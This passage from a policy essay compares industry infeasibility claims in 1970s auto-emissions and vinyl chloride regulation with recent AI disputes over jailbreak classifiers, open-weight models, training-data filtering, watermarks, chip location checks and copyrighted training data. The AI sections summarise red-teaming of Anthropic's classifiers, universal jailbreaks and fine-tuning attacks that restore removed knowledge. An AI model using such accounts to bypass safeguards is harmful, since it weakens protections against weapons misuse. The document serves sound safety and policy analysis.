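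Small firms have a further problem because they spread the cost of redesign over fewer sales. Seven of the 23 companies that supplied table saws in 2023 were small. The CPSC thought that most of these would have to license the technology from a competitor and that some might leave the market. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, called the analysis of these effects deficient and asked the CPSC to redo it.

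The CPSC considered exempting the larger types of saw, which most small manufacturers sell, but that would have left more than a third of the injuries unaddressed. It also considered letting each company keep its unprotected saws if it sold at least one protected model of each type, but buyers could have kept choosing the cheaper saw. Instead it proposed giving every company 36 months to comply, although such rules normally take effect within 180 days. Manufacturers thought a redesign would take one to three years, so a small firm that began late or ran into trouble could have missed the deadline.

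Giving extra time only to small firms costs the public much less than delaying the rule for everyone. Suppose each clean heater brings a net benefit of $25, and one small competitor makes 60,000 of the million heaters sold each year. A two-year delay for that firm costs the public $3 million, while the same delay for all five firms costs $50 million. The small firm should get its license at the start of those two years, or it will reach the later deadline without a heater it can legally sell.

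## Turning a demonstration into a rule that holds

A regulator can have a working product, proof that other firms could copy it and a promise of licenses, and still lose in court. Judges ask whether the law allows the rule and whether the agency has explained how its evidence supports it; they do not repeat the tests. In two American cases of the 1970s, an agency had demanded something that the industry had not yet achieved. The EPA lost the case over the 1975 car standards in February 1973, and OSHA won the case over vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, in January 1975. The outcomes differed in large part because a mistake would have had different consequences in each case.

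### What the EPA had to prove

The Clean Air Act allowed a suspension only if the companies established that the technology was not available, and the EPA argued that they had supplied too little evidence. The D.C. Circuit thought the agency came close to demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The companies had supplied all the data that existed, and the agency had not asked for more. The judges applied the usual standard in civil cases, which requires a party to show only that its claim is more likely true than not. The companies' test results met that standard unless the EPA could offset them with a sound prediction.

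The judges let the agency count improvements that companies could still make while tooling up. A Ford vice president testified that these could continue until November 1973. But the agency had to start from known equipment, give a reason for each improvement it assumed, and estimate how far off its forecast might be. It also had to explain any disagreement with the National Academy of Sciences, which had concluded in January 1972 that the technology was not yet available but thought the larger companies might succeed in time.

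The EPA published the details of its method 11 weeks after it refused the suspension, so the companies could not question them at the hearing. The majority regretted this but did not hold that it made the decision unlawful. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who agreed only with the result, thought the late publication was the most important issue. He doubted that judges could assess the statistics at all. He wanted them to make sure that opponents could challenge the agency's method before it decided, and that they had a limited right to cross-examine witnesses at the hearing. He would have allowed perhaps 30 extra days for this. The majority also required reasonable cross-examination when the agency reconsidered the case. To satisfy both opinions, a regulator should publish its method in draft, answer the objections, and let opponents cross-examine witnesses on the critical points before it decides.

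One firm's proof might have helped the EPA. The judges imagined the agency arguing that a single working light bulb is enough to prove the principle of electric light. They answered that the agency did not yet have a working bulb, only predictions. The EPA tested Honda's engine seven months after the refusal that the court was reviewing. An earlier test would have given the agency a working example, but the judges would still have asked how many other kinds of engine could comply.

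### Which products a rule may remove

The judges were inclined to accept the EPA's argument that meeting basic demand for new cars was enough, and did not think the "driving preferences of hot rodders" should outweigh clean air. But they wanted the agency to explain how it estimated that demand, because a large fall in production would put people out of work even if some clean cars were on sale.

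The International Harvester decision limited this argument. The company made light trucks and roomy passenger vehicles for hauling and towing, work that needed more engine power and produced hotter exhaust. The EPA agreed that these vehicles could not meet the limits, but replied that the company had to change how they performed and that the large carmakers could meet the demand for new cars without International Harvester. The judges refused to let a whole class of vehicle disappear this way. They found that Congress had written the 1975 limits for passenger cars, and told the EPA to take light trucks out of the rule.

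They did not give International Harvester its own delay. Ford's light trucks had the same difficulty, and the EPA had warned that an exempt company could sell a cheaper, better-performing vehicle than competitors that complied. If a limit really would spoil a product for its main use, it is therefore safer to exempt that kind of product than to exempt only the firm that complains.

### Weighing the two mistakes

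George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had explained why the agency might refuse a delay even if it was unsure the technology would work. It could relax the limits later if the technology failed, but it could not recover a year lost to an unnecessary delay.

The judges came to the opposite conclusion. The National Academy expected a one-year delay to add little pollution, because the 1974 rules already required much cleaner cars. Wrongly refusing the delay could leave the three largest carmakers without cars they could legally sell, in an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. The judges were sure that the government would never shut the industry down. Instead, it would probably relax the limit late, after companies had spent money preparing to meet it.

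This reasoning can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that firms can comply, L the loss from refusing a delay when they cannot, and G the loss from granting one when they can. Refusing is the better choice if

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose that a needless one-year delay of the heater limit costs the public $25 million, and that wrongly refusing the delay costs $225 million in lost sales and hurried changes. The regulator should then refuse only if it is more than 90 percent sure that firms can comply. An interim limit that secures half the benefit during the delay cuts the first cost to $12.5 million and raises the threshold to about 95 percent, which strengthens the case for a delay.

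The judges did not write out such a formula, and they may have set G too low. They counted the pollution from a single year and insisted that their decision gave no support to further suspensions. But Congress and the EPA granted more delays, and the full limits arrived five or six years late. A regulator considering one year of delay should also estimate the chance that it will lead to another.

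### The penalty on the firm that prepares

The judges were especially worried about Ford. In the 1972 data, Ford appeared ahead of General Motors, because it had worked closely with the supplier Engelhard on the noble-metal catalysts that the EPA favored. GM had concentrated on catalysts that used cheaper metals.

If the EPA refused the suspension and one of the three big carmakers then failed certification in 1974, the agency would probably relax the limit to whatever the company furthest behind could meet. Ford would already have tooled up for the stricter limit. Its cars would cost more to build and might drive worse, because the emission controls of the time hurt performance. Buyers could choose a rival's car that polluted more but drove better, and Ford would have been better off doing less to cut emissions.

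The two-firm heater market shows how large this penalty can be. With no rule, Alder and Birch each earn $30 million a year. Suppose Alder converts its factory at a cost of $15 a heater, and the regulator then drops the limit because Birch is not ready. If Alder cannot switch back that year, its profit falls to $20.8 million and Birch's rises to $35.2 million. If the regulator had kept the limit and made Birch comply at a cost of $60 a heater, Alder would have earned $40.8 million. A firm that expects regulators to give way therefore has good reason not to prepare for a rule or reveal that it can comply.

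The judges looked for a remedy but found none. The government could in theory make the leader license its patents, but by then each company would have committed to its own system. It could require the slower firm to meet the strict limit on a percentage of its vehicles, but the judges doubted that Congress had intended this. Congress could also compensate the leader, but a court could not assume that it would.

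Their concern was sound, but a different firm soon took the lead. By April 1973, Ruckelshaus's staff expected GM to be able to certify a much larger share of its sales than Ford. A rule that protects whichever firm turns out to be ready is safer than one written around the current leader.

### The limit on vinyl chloride

Chemical companies turn vinyl chloride into polyvinyl chloride, or PVC, the plastic in many pipes, floors and phonograph records. According to B.F. Goodrich's *Progress in Vinyl Chloride Containment* (1975), the company discovered in January 1974 that three employees from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. Goodrich told the government, and other companies soon reported deaths. In April OSHA cut the legal exposure limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50 ppm as an emergency measure. Tests sponsored by the industry's association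 then found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm, and in May OSHA proposed reducing exposure to a level instruments could not detect.

The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, a page on an advocacy website that collects industry warnings, quotes a claim that a limit below 50 ppm would require "liquidation of a major industry." But companies were discussing lower levels among themselves. Notes from Cleveland on 24 May, *Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting* (1974), list "not feasible" among the planned objections, but also record that an average of 25 ppm would be acceptable and that 10 ppm was a possibility once someone had developed the technology. In June, The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Unit Defends Vinyl Chloride Curbs* (1974) reported that a Labor Department study disputed the industry's claim and found that the technology "appears to be readily available."

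The companies preferred a later study that OSHA had commissioned from the consultants Foster D. Snell, who relied mainly on visits to plants and companies. Snell expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound if producers cut average exposure to between 2 and 5 ppm, and to 12.71 cents if they cut it to the "no-detectable" level. American companies made about 5.2 billion pounds a year, so these increases would come to about $15 million and $276 million a year. Nearly all the forecast cost came from removing the last few parts per million. Snell doubted that engineering could bring average exposure below 10 to 15 ppm in PVC plants, which had more difficulty containing the gas.

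### What Goodrich had shown

OSHA had a good demonstration of feasibility for most workers. According to OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), well over 95 percent of exposed workers were employed by fabricators, the companies that shape PVC into products. Almost all fabricators could reach 1 ppm with engineering controls, and several already had.

There was less evidence about the plants where roughly 6,500 people made the gas and the plastic. No plant of either kind was known to have reached 1 ppm, but OSHA also had no evidence that any had installed all the available controls. Goodrich testified that it had cut average exposure at several PVC plants from 35 to 40 ppm early in 1974 to 12 or 13 ppm by the summer hearings. In about half a year, it had reached the level that Snell considered the practical limit. It would still have to cut exposure by more than 90 percent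 to reach 1 ppm.

Goodrich did not offer these figures as proof that the rule was feasible. The president of its chemical company chaired the industry committee that proposed a final ceiling of 25 ppm for PVC plants, and Goodrich later joined the lawsuits against the rule. Its testimony deserved trust because it went against the company's own interest, but it directly supported only a limit of about 12 ppm. It supported a lower limit only if progress continued.

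OSHA adopted the final rule in October 1974. It limited average exposure to 1 ppm over an eight-hour day and allowed peaks of up to 5 ppm for at most 15 minutes. The agency admitted that the plants could not soon reach 1 ppm in every job, but predicted that they would eventually manage it in most jobs most of the time. It therefore required companies to use engineering controls as far as feasible and to protect workers with respirators where exposure remained too high.

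### Why the limit survived

The companies argued that OSHA had broken its own law, which required it to protect workers "to the extent feasible." The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), holding that OSHA could require improvements that industry had not yet developed. Justice Tom Clark, retired from the Supreme Court, wrote that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities." Companies had called the emergency limit of 50 ppm impossible, then made large improvements within weeks. Many still sent workers inside the reactors to chip plastic off the walls, although machines or high-pressure water could remove it.

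*OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a 1975 commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, agreed that the medical evidence supported the limit but found the discussion of feasibility far too brief. It quoted an observer who said that having "three cheerleaders" would not make compliance any easier for the industry. The criticism of Clark's remark is fair, but the respirators gave the decision a firmer basis. They were bulky and uncomfortable, but they blocked the gas, and some PVC companies already used them. If engineering controls could not get exposure below 10 ppm, a plant could still operate legally by using respirators. Companies could also ask OSHA to amend the rule for reasons beyond their control.

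In the earlier formula, respirators made L small, and the deaths of thirteen workers in PVC and fabricating plants had already made G large. OSHA could therefore act on a less certain forecast than the EPA could, because a carmaker that failed certification had no fallback comparable to respirators. The judges still gave the companies extra time by moving the effective date from 1 January to about 1 April 1975.

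Companies complied mostly by keeping the gas inside their equipment. They sealed leaks, changed their recipes and cleaning methods so that they opened the reactors less often, and removed more of the leftover gas from the plastic. Hooker Chemical had been among the firms predicting failure. Its representative said that it could not meet the proposed limit and keep its plants running, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*. Hooker's Mark Soble later described the company's automatic gas-monitoring system and, in *Process Gas Chromatographs*, credited the government with pushing Hooker into the work.

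Within about two years, nearly all American plants could meet the limit, and sales were still growing quickly. But the claim that some plants could not comply was partly right. Uniroyal decided to close its decades-old PVC plant in Painesville, Ohio, because of the investment OSHA and EPA standards would require.

The prediction that the industry would disappear was plainly wrong, but the actual cost of the standard is less certain. *OSHA's 1974 vinyl chloride standard*, a case study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared OSHA's forecasts with what happened. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), summarizing the office's wider report, wrote that the standard was far cheaper than opponents had predicted, but this is an advocate's summary and gives no figure.

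### Volvo changes sides

On 13 March 1972 Volvo became the first carmaker to ask for a suspension of the 1975 standards, which started the 60-day period in which the EPA had to decide all the requests. Volvo did not join the American companies' appeal. A year later, Ruckelshaus noted in the ruling printed by the Senate Committee on Public Works that most foreign manufacturers were reluctant to put catalysts on any 1975 car.

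From the 1977 model year, Volvo sold cars in California with a three-way catalyst and an oxygen sensor, the combination that later replaced Honda's engine. California was a logical first market because its limits on nitrogen oxides were stricter. Because these were production cars that anyone could buy and a regulator could test in ordinary use, they were better evidence than a prototype against claims that no car could control all three pollutants, or that drivers would not accept one that did.

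It is harder to establish what California and Congress did with this evidence. Congress rewrote the national schedule in August 1977, while the first of these Volvos were on sale, and set a nitrogen oxide limit of 1.0 gram for 1981 models. Legislators could have considered the car, but the timing alone does not show that they did. The new limit was weaker than the 0.4 grams originally due in 1976, so Volvo's success did not save the stricter standard. A small manufacturer's car could not show that the largest companies were ready to build millions like it.

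Volvo's change of position shows that a request for delay can go out of date. A regulator should ask firms that requested a delay to report again each year, because a firm that could not comply in 1972 may be selling the solution in 1977.

### Five ways to write the rule

A regulator with a convincing demonstration can refuse any delay, set an interim standard, apply the rule in one market first, charge firms that miss the limit, or reward those that meet it early.

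| Design | What speaks for it | Main risk | Infeasibility claim it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse delay | Firms that prepared keep their advantage | Other firms may have nothing legal to sell, so the regulator gives way | "Not at all," if a durable product exists and the industry can make enough |
| Interim standard | Pollution falls while firms catch up | The slowest firm sets the level, or one delay leads to another | "Not by the deadline" |
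| Start in one market | Factories and customers try the product on a small scale | Small production runs cost more | "Not at full scale" and "not without spoiling the product" |
| Fee for non-compliance | Slow firms stay open without undercutting those that comply | A low fee becomes a cheap permit to pollute | "Not at a bearable cost" and "not by every firm" |
| Reward for early compliance | The leader earns something even if the limit comes late | The public pays, and slow firms can ignore it | "Not at a bearable cost," because early sales reveal the real cost |

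Refusing to relax a rule works only if firms believe the regulator will not back down. The carmakers knew that the government would not close their industry, so an absolute deadline was less of a threat than it seemed. OSHA's refusal was more believable because a plant that missed the target could give its workers respirators and keep operating.

An interim standard should come with a fixed date for the full one. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to set interim limits at the greatest reduction that available technology could achieve, after considering the cost of applying it in time. Such a limit holds firms to what they can already do. Averaging the firms' own proposals would reward those that proposed the weakest limits.

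Ruckelshaus's decision to introduce catalysts in California first shows what makes a good first market. The state had its own inspectors and rules, and its major cities were far from other states, so drivers could not easily avoid its limits by buying a car elsewhere. Ford and GM expected the smaller scale to add no more than $45 to the price of a car. Honda and Mazda sold an unusually large share of their American cars there, so buyers could compare their engines with catalysts early. But the 1975 cars would go on sale in late summer 1974, only a few months before certification of the 1976 models began, which would leave engineers little time to use what they learned. A regulator should start the trial early enough for its results to affect the next design.

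Fees and rewards deal more directly with the problem the judges saw in Ford's position. The table uses the two heater firms again. Alder can comply for $15 a heater and Birch for $60, and each clean heater is worth $40 to the public.

| What the regulator does | Alder's yearly profit | Birch's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts no rule | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Enforces the limit on both | $40.8 million | $5.2 million |
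| Drops the limit after Alder has converted | $20.8 million | $35.2 million |
| Lets Birch pay $40 for each heater over the limit | $33.4 million | $12.2 million |
| Has no binding limit but pays Alder $20 for each clean heater | $33.4 million | $28.4 million |

With the fee, Alder earns more than it would have without any rule, so it does not regret preparing. Birch stays in business and pays the government about $12.8 million a year, which gives it a reason to find a cheaper solution. The regulator can also collect the fee from a firm it would be unwilling to close. The $40 fee matches the harm from a dirty heater. A fee of $10 would be less than Alder's cost of complying, so even Alder would earn more by paying it and polluting.

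The reward leaves Alder equally well off but costs the government about $10.6 million a year, and Birch keeps selling dirty heaters. A reward suits the period before a rule, when the regulator mainly needs someone to put a clean product on sale. Once that product has passed its tests, a binding limit with a fee for late firms does more to get the other firms to comply. The regulator should announce the fee together with the limit, before anyone has invested, so that Alder knows it will keep its advantage even if Birch fails to comply.

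## What AI companies have called infeasible and what others have shown

The carmakers and chemical companies stated their objections in hearings and lawsuits, so regulators knew which objections a demonstration had to address. In AI, the demonstrations are often easier to find than the claims. Only one of the five disputes described here, over copyright, included a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) saying in its own name that something was impossible. In the other four, the objections came mostly from trade groups and makers of open models, or were about expense and inconvenience.

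### Screening conversations about weapons

Companies train their AI models to refuse to help with chemical and biological weapons, but some users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training. A safety classifier is a second barrier, a smaller model or probe that screens the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous exchanges.

No AI company has made a well-known statement that such screening cannot be done. The clearest doubts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about its own first system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the extra computing and needless refusals had limited that system's "deployment viability." In the terms used for the heater, the doubts are about whether the cost is bearable and whether the product is spoiled.

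Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a written list of rules, which they called a constitution. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, which the researchers reworded and translated to add variety. They used these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. If the company learns of a new danger, it can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

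Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The company estimates they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public announcement, acknowledged that the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests.

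The researchers therefore built a more practical version. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95 percent of attacks, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. These results had the same weakness as Alder's separate prototypes, because the version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was not the more practical one. Anthropic also ran a bounty program in which someone found a universal jailbreak.

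The 2026 system needs much less computation because most of its screening reuses activations, the internal values the main model already calculates as it generates text. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of these values, estimates whether the conversation is becoming harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on one mid-sized model would need about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe runs on every conversation, and if its score is high enough, a separate classifier evaluates both the request and the answer. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. In a month of testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, only about 5.5 percent went to the second stage.

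Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three earlier ones. In the table, a serious failure is any attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing, with the older design as 100 | Serious failures per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
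| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a new computing overhead of about 1 percent, down from 23.7 percent. That figure is for Claude Opus 4.0, while the month-long trial was on Sonnet 4.5. Overhead is a share of the computing the main model uses, so a company that sells a smaller model would see a higher percentage from the same classifier.

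Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from the original 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. But in the table, the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so much of the drop probably came from changes other than the new design. The new rate is still impressively low. The system would refuse about 500 of every million requests, and some of those refusals would be correct.

The new system's low failure rate is weaker evidence of security than it appears, because it is based on one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures. If failures are independent, there would be roughly a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none at that rate, so the new system is probably, but not certainly, more secure. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

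Anthropic measured the overhead and refusals itself. It thanks the British and American governments' AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but its paper does not report their results separately. A regulator would want one of these groups to measure the overhead and examine a sample of refused requests.

Other developers could probably copy the method. Every company can read its own models' activations, and Anthropic has published the general method, though it withholds some details for security. OpenAI already uses a two-stage system for biology, in which a quick topic filter is followed by a check that takes more compute. But a rival would have to train a new probe for each of its models, and nobody has published a trial in which another company reached 1 percent by following Anthropic's paper. It is unclear whether any lawmaker or regulator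 has cited these results to argue that a rule is feasible.

### Open models and California's SB 1047

Classifiers of this kind work only while the company runs the model. An open-weight model has public parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can download it, modify it and run it without the classifier. This difference was central to the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks and guard against catastrophic misuse. State senator Scott Wiener sponsored the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

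The bill drew several real infeasibility claims. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill's requirements "technically infeasible." It had two main objections. First, developers would have needed a way to shut down a model and everything derived from it, which they cannot do once other people have copies. Second, the bill exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but a model would fail the test if experts could add those capabilities through fine-tuning (further training). Since fine-tuning can add almost anything, the AI Alliance thought this condition "nearly impossible to meet."

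Other opponents made similar claims in softer language. An industry coalition that included the software association SIIA (2024) objected in May to liability for uses that developers do not control. In June, Meta's deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "perhaps impossible to comply with" for open models. Mozilla (2024), in a letter with the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, said developers would have to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify."

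Some of these objections were about what the bill required. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee replied that developers would have to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million in computing to train. If so, the objection about shutdowns could be answered without a technical demonstration. But the claim about fine-tuning was technical, and lawmakers made a version of it too. House Science Committee Democrats in Washington wrote to California's Assembly speaker that the methods behind the bill, such as standards and tests, were "significantly underdeveloped."

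The closest thing to an answer appeared in August 2025, almost a year after the veto. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Oxford, so one of the groups that had signed the letter against SB 1047 now helped to test a way of doing part of what the bill asked. They filtered the training text like this:

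1. They used a language model to draw up a list of terms that appear in documents about biological threats.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90 percent of documents had fewer than two and went straight through.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, read the rest and separated ordinary biology from material related to weapons.
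4. The researchers removed or replaced the flagged documents and trained new models from the beginning.

The classifier used about 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model did. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. This takes less computing but discards more harmless science.

The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biological threats but showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred. This was good evidence against the idea that no safeguard a developer builds can last once a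 model is public.

However, it did not refute the AI Alliance's claim. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Training one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The AI Alliance gave the bill's threshold as 10²⁶, more than 4,000 times as many. A much larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, and only a test at that scale would show whether it does.

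The models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool. Adding another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. They tested for harmless knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous kind, and did not test other harms covered by the bill, such as cyberattacks. A law requiring developers to filter their training data would now be easier to defend than one requiring them to guarantee the result.

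Several frontier developers have said they filter training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked the outcome. Those companies could supply the missing evidence about large models. The researchers published their own models and filtering code, so anyone can repeat the smaller tests. It is unclear whether any legislator has used the results, and they came too late for the vote on SB 1047.

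### Marking text that a machine wrote

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but software can detect. Google's version, SynthID-Text, uses a secret key to slightly adjust the model's probabilities for each possible next token. A single token is not enough to reveal the watermark, but over a long enough passage, the model's choices match the key more often than they would by chance. The watermark can be added without retraining the model and detected without running it.

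Google added the watermark to its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and published the results in *Nature* that October. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no loss of quality. These ratings are a crude measure, but with so many responses a large drop would probably have shown up. Pushmeet Kohli, a Google DeepMind vice president and co-author, told Axios that the watermark did not require much computation.

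OpenAI had a watermark too, but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had debated releasing it for about two years, and that in a survey nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said a watermark would put them off. OpenAI also worried about the effect on people who write English as a second language. Its argument was roughly that a watermark would make the product worse, not that watermarking was infeasible. Some users would have found it worse because they could no longer pass off ChatGPT's writing as their own.

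In Google's ratings, people liked watermarked answers as much as others, but users who did not know about the watermark had no reason to object to it. The ratings therefore don't resolve OpenAI's concern about what customers would do if they knew. A student who wants an untraceable essay may choose a chatbot without a watermark, so the first company to add one risks losing business to the rest. A rule for every company would remove much of that disadvantage. It would work less well for open-weight models, because users run the step that adds the watermark and can leave it out.

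Rivals can otherwise copy the watermark easily. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* reported that Google DeepMind had released the method as open-source software, so other companies do not have to invent their own. Google DeepMind (2024) warned that the watermark "isn't a silver bullet." A detector also recognizes only text from companies whose keys it has, so teachers or newspapers would need one that covered all the main chatbots.

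Whether this demonstration matters to a regulator depends on the wording of the law. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them, using methods that are reliable "as far as this is technically feasible." A company could therefore argue that its text cannot carry a reliable mark, and Google's large trial would be strong evidence against that. California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in images, video and audio but not in text, so a text watermark has little bearing on it. Lawmakers passed both acts in 2024, before Google published its results, so neither relied on them.

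### Checking where AI chips are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them through other countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and eight House members from both parties followed with their own version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Under the act, chipmakers would have to include a way to verify a chip's location before exporting it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that exporters would have to report credible evidence that chips had been diverted.

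One way to check a location is to time a signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that trusted servers around the world would send messages to a chip and measure how long it took to answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets an answer in 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometers from Singapore. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the chip may have moved or the network may just have been busy.

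Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, resisted the checks without calling them impossible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The company also argued that location checks were not foolproof, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. The foundation supports the bill but agrees that dishonest owners could deceive a software check more easily than one built into the chip.

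Trade associations came closer to an infeasibility claim. The CAIS Action Fund, which also backs the bill, reports that they called the technology untested, asked for years of further review and wanted it "validated at a global deployment scale" first. These objections concern the deadline and whether the technology works at full scale. The CAIS Action Fund objects that nobody can meet the last condition, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software checks were "technically feasible to develop," and says that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the quotation is accurate, Nvidia had conceded that such checks could be built.

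Google provided the best-known demonstration, though not deliberately. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centers for security. Google did not comment. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who was preparing a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules, posted the article on his official website. His allies could argue that a major technology company was already doing what the chipmakers found difficult.

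Google's example is weaker than it looks because Google owns the chips, the buildings and the network, and its staff have no reason to hide a chip from their employer. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, and the rule targets the few who would try to deceive the company. A regulator relying on Google's practice would be making the same kind of leap that the EPA made when it applied one carmaker's catalyst results to another's cars.

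In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia itself had built software to show where its chips are (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, The Standard). Customers choose whether to use it, and it cannot shut a chip down remotely, according to the financial website Parameter. This tool largely settles whether the chips can report a location, but it does not show that the check would catch a smuggler, who would not install the software. A fair test would measure how often the system catches a team that is given chips and tries to fake their location.

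The remaining objection is that location checks could make the chips less secure or harder to sell. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained backdoors, hidden ways for Americans to get around their security. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the company firmly denied this, and that software experts thought location checks could work without weakening a chip's security. Chinese customers may still distrust the chips, and Nvidia would then lose sales even if the software worked well.

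Nobody seems to have published a measured cost for any of this. The bill's supporters call the method cheap, but they have an interest in saying so. They also point out that the bill leaves the choice of technology open and allows on-site inspections, which would help with data centers that do not connect to outside servers. An independent trial on a few thousand exported chips would measure both the cost and the error rate, and meet much of the demand for proof at scale.

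### Training on text with permission

The clearest infeasibility claim by a frontier developer concerns copyright rather than safety. In December 2023 OpenAI sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models, and the press reported it the next month. Asked about ways of building models without copyrighted data, OpenAI (2024) replied that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials." It added that models trained only on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago would not meet people's needs. OpenAI thus combined two claims, that compliance is impossible and that it is possible only by spoiling the product.

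The first statement is hard to dispute if read literally, because copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog posts and computer code. Even text under an open license is usually still in copyright, but its owner has given everyone permission in advance to use it. The practical question is whether a company could train a leading model using only text it had permission to use. OpenAI did not address that possibility separately in its reply, although it mentioned in the same document that it had licensed material from the Associated Press.

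Researchers have since trained models on public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of such text and two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, trained on one trillion and two trillion tokens from it. According to the paper, they did better than models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. This result counters the suggestion that text used with permission produces only a curiosity.

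The result depends on which rival model is chosen. Models trained on the same amount of text can differ greatly in how carefully their makers selected it, and selection methods have improved. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared training collections using smaller models of 1.7 billion parameters. Models trained on Comma's text did better than those trained on an earlier open collection, but worse than those trained on the best selections of web text.

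Training on MixtureVitae, another permissively licensed collection, gave nearly the same average score across 11 tests as training on a strong web collection. Almost all of MixtureVitae's gains came from two tests that reward text resembling instructions. On the other nine, it averaged 0.59, against 0.64 for the web collection. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* concludes that the license alone does not predict how good a model will be, since selection, scale and the mix of material all matter.

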